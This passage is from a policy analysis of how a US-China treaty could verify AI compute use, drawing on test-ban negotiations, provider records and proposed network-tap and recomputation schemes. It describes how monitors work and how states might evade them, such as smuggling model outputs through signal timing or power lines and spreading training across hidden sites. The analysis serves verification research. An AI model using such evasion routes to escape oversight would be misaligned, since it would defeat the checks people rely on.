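The main danger for China is having to answer an accusation. If the United States said that the thousand chips had trained a forbidden model, China could refute the claim only by showing other governments, perhaps dozens of them, what the chips had really done. China's experience with chemical weapons inspections is encouraging. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them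 were at civilian industrial sites. China evidently can open sensitive commercial premises to foreigners when an international organization sends the inspectors and every member has the same duty.

### How China treated American intelligence in the test-ban talks

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), negotiated in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, offers a test of these inferences. It was to have its own network of sensors, the International Monitoring System, whose data all members would share. The United States also wanted states to be able to request inspections based on "national technical means", meaning a government's own satellites, sensors and similar sources. Only a few states had many such sources, and China expected those states to use them selectively.

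*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the talks by a campaigner and analyst who followed them in Geneva, reports that Washington wanted to allow any kind of data in support of an inspection request, while China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national data entirely. Both said that false American intelligence had harmed them. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, accused the United States of appointing itself the world's police. China called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and in September 1995 it declared that it would not accept an inspection triggered by them.

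China had proposed that the shared network include satellites, which all the members would pay for, and some 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites far too expensive, and experts worried that lightning would set off the sensors. The proposal may have been partly tactical, but it fits China's complaint, which was about who owned the evidence rather than about surveillance itself.

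Other countries proposed compromises. Russia would accept national data of the kind the shared network collected, but not intercepted communications or reports from spies. France proposed giving different weight to national and shared data, and South Africa wanted the treaty organization to assess whatever governments submitted. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, insisted that excluding national data would wreck the treaty, because the Senate and the intelligence agencies would never accept it.

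Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chair, settled the question in a draft of June 28, 1996, which let states use national technical means if they had obtained the information consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". The negotiators understood this phrase to rule out espionage. Article IV of the treaty allows a state to base an inspection request on data from the shared network, on "relevant technical information" from national means, or on both. It also adds respect for state sovereignty to the legal principles that national means must observe. *ARTICLE IV*, an American commentary on the clause archived by the Federation of American Scientists, maintains that this addition creates no further constraint, so Washington conceded very little in the wording.

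China gained more from the voting rules. Under Ramaker's draft, a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, could have approved an inspection. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, and threatened not to sign. It settled for 30, which Johnson identifies as the only substantive change to the June text. North America and Western Europe have 10 seats and Eastern Europe has 7. Even if all 17 voted for an American request, it would still need 13 votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The Council can also penalize a state for a frivolous or abusive request, for example by making it pay for the inspection.

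The procedure lets the accused state respond early. When a request arrives, the head of the organization must immediately ask that state for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours, and the Council must decide within 96 hours. The accuser must submit all the data on which it based the request, but it can leave out data it chose not to rely on. The organization's technical staff may not say whether anyone has broken the treaty, because only the member states can judge that.

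China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report in Stanford University's collection that is sympathetic to the Chinese delegation, explains that China held out in the final stage over possible abuse of inspections and over which states had to join before the treaty took effect. China was not entirely satisfied with the text but accepted it as broadly balanced and the best it could get. It has since cooperated with the treaty's shared monitoring system. Global Times (2025) reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, had attended a ceremony to certify seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai.

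China's flat refusal in 1995 became conditional acceptance in less than a year, so its current objections to long-arm jurisdiction may not be its final position on evidence. But the precedent is limited in two ways. First, China never ratified the treaty, so the compromise has never bound it in practice. Second, a cloud provider's file differs from a seismic signal or a satellite photograph because it names a particular company and a government obtained it by threatening the provider with penalties. China could argue that such a file isn't technical information and belongs with the human sources that Russia wanted to exclude.

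### The accusation of February 2026

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it.

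The treaty organization replied the same day with a statement from Floyd, quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, that the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On February 17 another American official gave a time and a seismic magnitude of 2.75 for the alleged test, and Floyd issued a more detailed statement saying that the system had picked up two very small events twelve seconds apart. The system can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

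Independent analysts didn't settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found no sign of a test in satellite images. By February 17 no other government had confirmed the American claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM.

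At a briefing on February 11, China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own nuclear tests. The charge about motive had some basis, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and DiNanno had mentioned this immediately before making the accusation. China could easily question American motives in the same way if U.S. officials accused it of breaking a limit on compute while arguing that America should no longer observe the limit.

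If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have requested an inspection, and China would have had three days to explain. Neither country has ratified it, so the dispute could not go beyond an American accusation and a Chinese denial. Floyd's careful answer was still useful because the organization owns instruments that neither side controls and could say exactly how much they had detected. A compute body that depended on American provider records would have had no evidence of its own to compare with the accusation.

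### Three degrees of acceptance

Whether China would accept American records depends on how they could be used against it. A treaty might treat them as proof of a violation, as grounds for a question that China must answer, or as a claim that China may choose to rebut.

China is very unlikely to accept records compelled by the United States as proof. That would let an international body find China in breach based on an American file alone, and in Geneva China fought for more than two years to stop American data from triggering even an inspection. China might agree on some facts, such as the total of 2.16 million chip-hours in the Malaysian case, if its own company's invoices showed the same number, but then much of the proof would come from those invoices.

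It seems plausible that China would accept the records as grounds for a question, since it accepted roughly this role for national data in 1996. On similar terms, the United States would have to submit the underlying records, not a summary by its intelligence agencies. More than a simple majority of members would have to approve an inspection, and a state that made abusive accusations would face penalties. The same rules would have to apply to records on American companies.

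A compute treaty's timetable could be much slower than the CTBT's. The United States wanted fast CTBT inspections because aftershocks fade and radioactive xenon escapes soon after an explosion, while China wanted a slower process in Geneva. Billing records last for years if the law requires providers to keep them, so a compute treaty could give China several weeks to question its own company with little loss of evidence.

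The CTBT has no counterpart to the export control problem, however. A Chinese answer about an earthquake near a test site didn't help anyone decide who could buy Chinese goods, whereas an answer about who had used a thousand chips, and for what, could lead the company to lose its supplier. China would probably want such answers to go only to the international body, and would also want some assurance about access to chips. If Washington kept the November rule unchanged and offered neither, China would have little reason to go beyond the lowest degree of acceptance.

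That lowest degree is already available. Without any treaty, the United States can publish a provider's records, and China can call them groundless, as it did with the alleged nuclear test, or stay silent without formal consequence. The US claim could still carry some weight with other governments if it included an invoice, dates and a building that someone could visit, which is more than most intelligence allegations offer. But a state that has only the right to rebut can choose not to use it, and then the records do little to verify anything.

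### Signs of openness in the 2026 summits

Relations between Presidents Trump and Xi were warmer in 2026 than the ministries' statements suggest. The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Washington meeting, the two governments announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the White House's account of the agreement. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

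A channel for incidents could let governments ask questions privately before making public accusations, but it would not amount to verification, because each government decides what to tell the other and neither has to prove anything. The CTBT encourages states to ask privately first, and the Arms Control Association notes that a state must respond within 48 hours when another member asks it to clarify a suspicious event. If American officials had a worrying file on a Chinese customer, they could ask about it through the channel, and China could check with the company without conceding that the file was admissible anywhere.

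The Shenzhen meeting took place on November 19, the day the rule on remote access came into force. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi's words committed China to very little. Because the United States had refused cooperation, he could call for it without saying what China would let anyone check.

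Trump's refusal matters more for the argument about provider records. Most good replies to China's objections require American concessions, such as reports on American customers or a limit on how licensing officials use the data. A president who opposes global rules on AI is unlikely to make those concessions. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved and that the two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade.

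## The case for measurements that rely on no company's word

China would probably object to American company records mostly because of who collected them and who chose what to pass on. Several research groups have designed checks that would avoid both problems by having inspectors or instruments gather the evidence at the data center.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes the least trust. Its design has to work even if the inspected party is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies", and even if the inspecting party is a similar pact that wants to steal the other side's models. Its author, Cankaya, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Cankaya also doubts that rivals would trust commercial hardware and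 software vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". This doubt applies at least as well to an American cloud company that depends on export licenses.

Cankaya also expects that coarse totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, won't be enough to catch covert AI development, and billing records are coarser still. But Cankaya has in mind rules that would ban unapproved models and certain uses. A total would be much more useful if a treaty only capped the size of training runs.

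### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues propose a declaration scheme in which owners and users of compute would report it. They also describe six layers of verification that could test these reports. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

The first layer uses security features inside AI chips. It offers the closest view of what the chips are doing, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' suppliers. The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors would presumably object to that. Two other layers use separate devices that technicians could add to existing chips. Network taps intercept data moving between chips, and sensors measure things like power use. The remaining three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

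States could start using the personnel layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Relying on national intelligence would also revive the complaint China made in the test-ban talks about evidence that only a few powerful states can collect. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them.

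### How a network tap could test a declaration

Suppose the operator of the Malaysian data center declares that its thousand chips spent March running an approved chatbot. A verifier wants to test this without seeing the model or anyone's conversations. Cankaya's design would work roughly as follows:

1. Network taps copy the traffic on the cables connecting groups of chips to the outside world. This includes the questions that reach the chatbot and the answers it sends back.
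2. Each tap converts batches of traffic into hashes, the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that could show whether anyone had edited a provider's records. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and a log of what it contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching traffic into isolated computers inside the data center, along with the model that supposedly produced it. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails.
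4. The isolated computers put the recorded questions through the model again and compare the answers with the recorded ones. They also check that the model is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the sample passed. Otherwise it learns which hashes are suspicious, and an investigation begins.

The verifier can check a small part of the work and still have a good chance of catching a cheat. If a fraction *p* of the work is false and the verifier checks *n* random samples, the chance of finding at least one false sample is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that every check works. Three hundred checks give a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1 percent of its work, and about 3,000 give the same chance if the operator falsifies 0.1 percent. These numbers barely depend on the data center's size, but a cheater can hide more in a larger one. In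 a cluster of 100,000 chips, 1 percent is 1,000 chips, as many as in the whole Malaysian rental.

A company that secretly trained a model on monitored chips would also have to get the model out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a tap meant to make it infeasible to smuggle results out through the tapped cables, including by hiding them in the timing of the signals. Someone could still try radio waves or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to stop them. At one kilobit a second, a model of 100 billion 8-bit numbers would take about 25 years to leak. A short written answer would take a few seconds, so the defense works much better against secret training than against secret use of an approved model.

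### Which computers to trust

The fourth step needs a computer whose results both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running the sensitive computations in a data center that the parties have jointly verified, and installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each ordinary data center.

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building advanced chips that two rivals can both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would instead use at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator's side, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would get the same data, and nothing would leave the room unless their results agreed. Both sides would need to inspect only simple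 parts with no computing logic, such as a splitter that copies the light in one glass fiber into two.

However, two computers can get slightly different answers from the same calculation even when nobody has cheated, because AI chips round numbers as they go and different hardware may add them in a different order. Cankaya proposes that the operator log the details that affect rounding, so that another machine can reproduce the original calculation exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model that is tiny compared with the models a treaty would cover. The software was a proof of concept and had not been optimized for speed.

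Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the isolated computers, but they are still slow. In one published test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (fragments of text).

Another difficulty is that the cheapest taps are better suited to checking how finished models are run than to checking training. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the facility's price. To check that chips are only running a model, technicians could put taps around groups of a few hundred chips. To check a declared training run, they might have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its much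 faster internal links. So a treaty that banned large training runs at a site would be easier to verify than one that allowed them within limits.

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centers to count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, as MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 review by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggests. States could do this almost immediately with current technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also rely on tracking chips in their draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

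In the Malaysian case, a thousand H100s would normally sit in 125 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers with the operator's declaration and open a random selection of servers. Serial numbers alone would not be enough, since the Super Micro case allegedly involved dummy servers with copied stickers. Inspectors might also have to test the machines while they run. Cankaya describes a memory challenge, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then demands random pieces of it back before a deadline. The test is meant to show that the memory holds nothing else, but a dummy server would presumably fail it too.

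A chip count shows how much computing power is in a building, but not what anyone did with it or that the user was in Hangzhou. If inspectors find 40,000 chips at a country's declared sites, they still need to compare that number with the country's total. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centers partly because so few companies make chips, but the natural starting point would be those companies' production and sales figures. Even this approach would probably rely on some company data, at least at first.

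MIRI compares such visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. Under the last of these, New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, and each missile and bomber had a unique identifier that inspectors could check. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty ran until February 2026. Inspectors need a government's continuing permission, whereas Washington can still get an American provider's records after relations break down.

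### What engineers had built by late 2026

Interest in these tools grew during 2026. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects, one at Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, and one at the startup Lucid Computing.

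Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps and a method for checking a model's outputs despite rounding differences. This is fairly close to the procedure in the Malaysian example. Amodo's announcement gives no results. A successful test on one rack would not show whether the system could withstand a hostile government or work across a large data center.

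Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's project in more detail. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary workloads on them. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. Over 18 months, the institute's own team will try to defeat it with methods including faked power readings, forged security certificates and physical tampering. Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance and has agreed to publication of the results even if they are bad.

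The targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent and detecting when someone has moved the chips without permission. Lucid Computing has published these targets and the design, but its announcement gives no results either. The company also concedes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The Malaysian rental alone is more than 60 times the size of the pilot.

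The choice of technology may matter as much as the scale. Lucid Computing verifies which model is loaded partly through security features built into commercial processors. Cankaya objects that such features require trust in the supply chain, which for Nvidia chips means trusting an American company in a different way. Lucid Computing responds by cross-checking several kinds of evidence so that no single component decides the result. The independent attacks should give some indication of whether that works.

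Lucid Computing also cites Amodo's progress report on the whole field. The underlying algorithms have improved a lot, but Amodo graded physical security, the secure installation of taps and the security of the recomputing servers as "not on track". Attempts to break a recomputation system had not started.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computing could not be verified if states introduced them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make some pessimistic assumptions, such as that militaries will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. Their estimate depends on governments making that effort, and two small pilots are a modest start.

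### Access and hidden sites

Governments could spend those five years well and still fail to agree on access. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that the inspections were meant to check for.

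The Malaysian case could be easier than one in China, because inspectors would need permission from Malaysia and the American provider, and Beijing could not keep them out. There are also some signs of Chinese interest in technical methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, examines several approaches to verification and calls for mutually trusted research on them. It says that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussion with public authorities.

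Secret data centers are a harder problem because a tap can't monitor a building that inspectors don't know about. Lucid Computing says it cannot verify what happens on undeclared equipment. MIRI warns that monitoring large sites would encourage cheaters to spread training across many small ones. Harack and colleagues assume that training spread this way would lose little efficiency. If so, a treaty would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. States would have to look for hidden sites by other means, such as satellite images, informants and intelligence.

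### A stopgap or a source of disputes

Supporters of provider records can reasonably ask what a treaty would use in the meantime. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check compliance with inspectors and satellites until technical verification allowed the centers to reopen. This would make company records unnecessary, but governments would give up far more than under a limit on training.

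Records could also reveal undeclared use in places without taps. If China left the thousand chips out of its declaration, inspectors would learn from the American provider's file which building to visit and which month to ask about. If a treaty gave each country a fixed allowance of compute, somebody would also have to establish which country's customer had used the chips. A tap can help identify the computation, but not the parent company of a Singapore subsidiary that ran it. The customer's nationality matters less if the treaty bans certain training runs no matter who carries them out.

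The case against using records even temporarily is that they could produce accusations that nobody can resolve. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. But if the parties got used to excusing faults, cheaters could pass off violations as accidents. Cankaya therefore wants them to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps, ending with a judgment of whether the problem was due to error or malice.

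Cankaya discusses mismatched hashes, but it seems fair to infer that the argument also applies to provider records. A provider might misidentify a customer's owner, or fail to notice that the customer had resold its chips. With a recomputation system, the parties could rerun a disputed sample, but that wouldn't settle who owned a shell company, and the two governments might produce conflicting documents.

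Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after a record raises suspicion. A mistaken record wastes a few days if inspectors have a right to visit, but without that right it could lead to a public dispute like the one over the alleged Chinese nuclear test. The records would be most dangerous before inspections begin, which is also when their supporters most want to use them. On-site counting could shorten the wait for inspections considerably. Inspectors with an American invoice could go to Malaysia and confirm that a thousand chips were there, but without taps already in place, they would have trouble finding out what the chips had done in March.

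## How much of a rival's computing a provider can see

Inspectors can use an American invoice to find a building in Malaysia only if the Chinese customer rented from an American company. Chinese companies get most of their computing power in other ways. They own chips in China, some bought legally, some smuggled, and some made by Huawei and its domestic competitors. They also rent from Japanese, Southeast Asian and Gulf companies, whose records Washington can't get as easily.

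### Estimates of China's compute

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. The most detailed public breakdown for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026.

| Kind of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Who would have records of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | The owner, in China |
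| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | The owner, in China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | The owner, if anyone |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | A provider abroad, American or not |

One estimate puts China's total computing at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 36 percent of it rented through remote access. Jeong (2026), in the Korean article *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*, reports a newer estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which puts the total at 4.6 million by the end of 2026 and the rented share at 24 percent. Both estimates imply rentals of roughly a million H100-equivalents, although they may rely on some of the same reporting.

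Neither breaks down the rented chips by the provider's nationality, and nobody seems to have published such a breakdown. The 24 to 36 percent is therefore an upper limit on what American providers could see. If American providers owned half of the rented chips, they would see 12 to 18 percent of China's compute.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound the answer using public information. Adding up reported deals gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted chips whose owners don't rent them out, chips sold to China, and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. That left about 9 million, which Chinese companies could in principle have rented. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range, if the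 press reports are accurate.

The four major American cloud providers could narrow that range considerably by each publishing the share of their compute that serves companies headquartered in China. ChinaTalk asked all four for that figure, and none would give it.

Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large training runs. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that the chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centers, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one site. The rented chips may therefore matter more to a limit on training than their share of the total suggests.

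### Who rents to Chinese companies

Most of the deals that journalists have described in detail involve non-U.S. providers. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026) lists two from late 2025. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In December, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

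Part of the largest of these deals was still only planned. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. But Aolani said in March that it was running about $100 million worth of hardware, 4 percent of the $2.5 billion in the headline. Even if Aolani installs everything, the three deals total roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the estimated million.

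Oracle is the main known American provider. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of both Oracle and Google, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on that month's chip rule. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of remote compute. How much American providers can see of Chinese AI may therefore depend heavily on ByteDance's relationship with Oracle.

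Export law helps explain why Chinese companies rent computing power. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. Until November 2026, it was much easier for a Chinese company to use chips that somebody else owned.

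Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer data centers in third countries to those in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, they have a similar reason to prefer non-American providers, especially if they plan to break a treaty. So an American provider that handled 10 percent of China's compute would probably see much less than 10 percent of the violations.

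### American clouds inside China

Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in mainland China under their own brands, but Chinese companies run the services. Sinnet operates Amazon's Beijing region, Ningxia Western Cloud Data (NWCD) operates its Ningxia region, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure in China. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Chinese regulations require these operating partners and that it is hard to say how far American jurisdiction extends to them.

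A customer in Beijing who wants Amazon's cloud service signs a contract with Sinnet, a Chinese company that checks the customer's identity, sends the bill and keeps the customer's file. Amazon supplies the technology. It presumably knows how much revenue the region brings in and may see some technical data. An American court can order a company to produce only what it possesses or controls, so it may not be able to get the file from Amazon.

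For treaty purposes, these services belong with China's domestic compute, even though they carry American brand names. An estimate of American coverage based on brand names would wrongly include them.

### What Megaspeed's books leave out

Intermediaries can hide who is using the computing even when a provider keeps detailed records. Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the large data center in Kota Tinggi, is a recent example. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal documents on 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. The documents list US$13.3 billion (16.7 billion Singapore dollars) in contracts for Nvidia hardware whose export to China the United States restricts.

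Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was apparently renting the systems rather than buying them. At about $3.45 million each, the systems were probably whole racks. If each held 72 chips, as Nvidia's large Blackwell racks do, the 615 systems would contain about 44,000 chips.

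These records are much better than those most outsiders see, but they don't identify the end users. Reuters couldn't tell from them whether Chinese companies had logged in remotely, and found no evidence in them that any hardware had reached China.

The supply chain explains some of the gap. Megaspeed bought equipment from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer that Washington blacklisted in 2023. In a chain like this, Nvidia knows which server maker bought its chips, the server maker knows that Megaspeed bought the servers, and Megaspeed knows that Apex reserved them. Perhaps only Alibaba knows whose engineers used them and for what. The American companies in the chain are the furthest from the user, and no American cloud provider is involved.

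Better customer checks would have solved part of the problem. A search of corporate filings, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends before any export, might well have revealed that Alibaba was behind Apex. But such a search can't show what happens after the sale.

The smuggling allegations go much further than these documents. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* (2026) relays a report that Megaspeed's former head helped move 240,000 restricted chips into China. China has called the accusations against her groundless, and nobody has proved them. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on November 23, it cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*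 (2026). That wording could also describe a company that had never diverted chips. Alibaba denies ever diverting chips.

Inspections have not settled the matter either. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which Megaspeed said that American officials, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia also says it investigated and debunked the claims. But the case went from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department, and Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for fraud and misleading its suppliers. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company is now examining its own compliance with export controls.

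An international body with all of this evidence could be fairly confident that an Alibaba subsidiary had contracted for a very large amount of compute, but it could not tell who had used the compute or whether any chips had gone to China.

If chips did go to China, the provider's later records would not show them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from comparing two governments' trade figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of that gap may have innocent explanations, but no cloud company's records would have revealed the gap.

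### What Chinese providers could report about Americans

Chinese providers probably know very little about American AI developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, all American, as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute in 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic mainly uses Amazon and Google, and presumes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions mostly use chips their parent companies own.

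No figure for the American customers of Chinese clouds seems to be public. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud and computing services brought in nearly $9 billion between July and September, and quotes a Beijing consultant who says much of the AI-related revenue comes from China. *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. They may therefore learn more about Southeast Asian customers. But an American developer can rent better chips at home, from companies its government doesn't regard as a security threat.

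The United States also has much more compute than China. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, compared with about 10 percent in China.

### Equal duties in invented numbers

Suppose China uses 100 units of compute: 75 at home, 10 rented from American providers and 15 rented from providers in other countries. The United States uses 1,000 units, of which 0.5 comes from Chinese providers and the rest from American companies. These numbers are invented, though the ratio between the two totals is not far from Epoch AI's estimate.

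Suppose a treaty requires each country's providers to report their customers from the other country. The treaty has formal reciprocity because the duties are identical. American providers report 10 of China's 100 units of compute, or 10 percent, while Chinese providers report 0.5 of America's 1,000 units, or 0.05 percent. Washington therefore sees 20 times as many units as Beijing does, and a share of its rival's compute that is 200 times as large.

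Washington has a large advantage on both measures, but which one matters more depends on what the treaty limits. If it caps each country's total compute, the share matters more, because a government wants to know how much is missing from its rival's declaration. If it caps individual training runs, the number of units may matter more, because 10 units might be enough for a forbidden run and 0.5 might not.

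Chinese providers could not realistically win enough American business to give Beijing the same 10 percent visibility. They would need 100 units of it, 200 times what they have in the example. China could more plausibly ask for a different kind of evidence, such as the right to send inspectors to American data centers containing 100 units. Each government would then have independent evidence on a tenth of the other's compute. But this informational reciprocity would depend on unequal duties, and American negotiators would have to explain to the Senate why Chinese inspectors could count chips in the United States when American inspectors could not do the same in China.

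### Reporting every large customer

A treaty could instead require providers to report all their large customers, including domestic ones. In the example, American and Chinese companies would then report 85 of China's 100 units and all 1,000 of America's. If providers in other countries joined, they would report the remaining 15.

The duty to report customers would also need to cover a company's own use of its chips, or some of the largest developers in both countries would escape it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and it has no customer to report when it trains a model on its own chips. The same is true of Alibaba and ByteDance.

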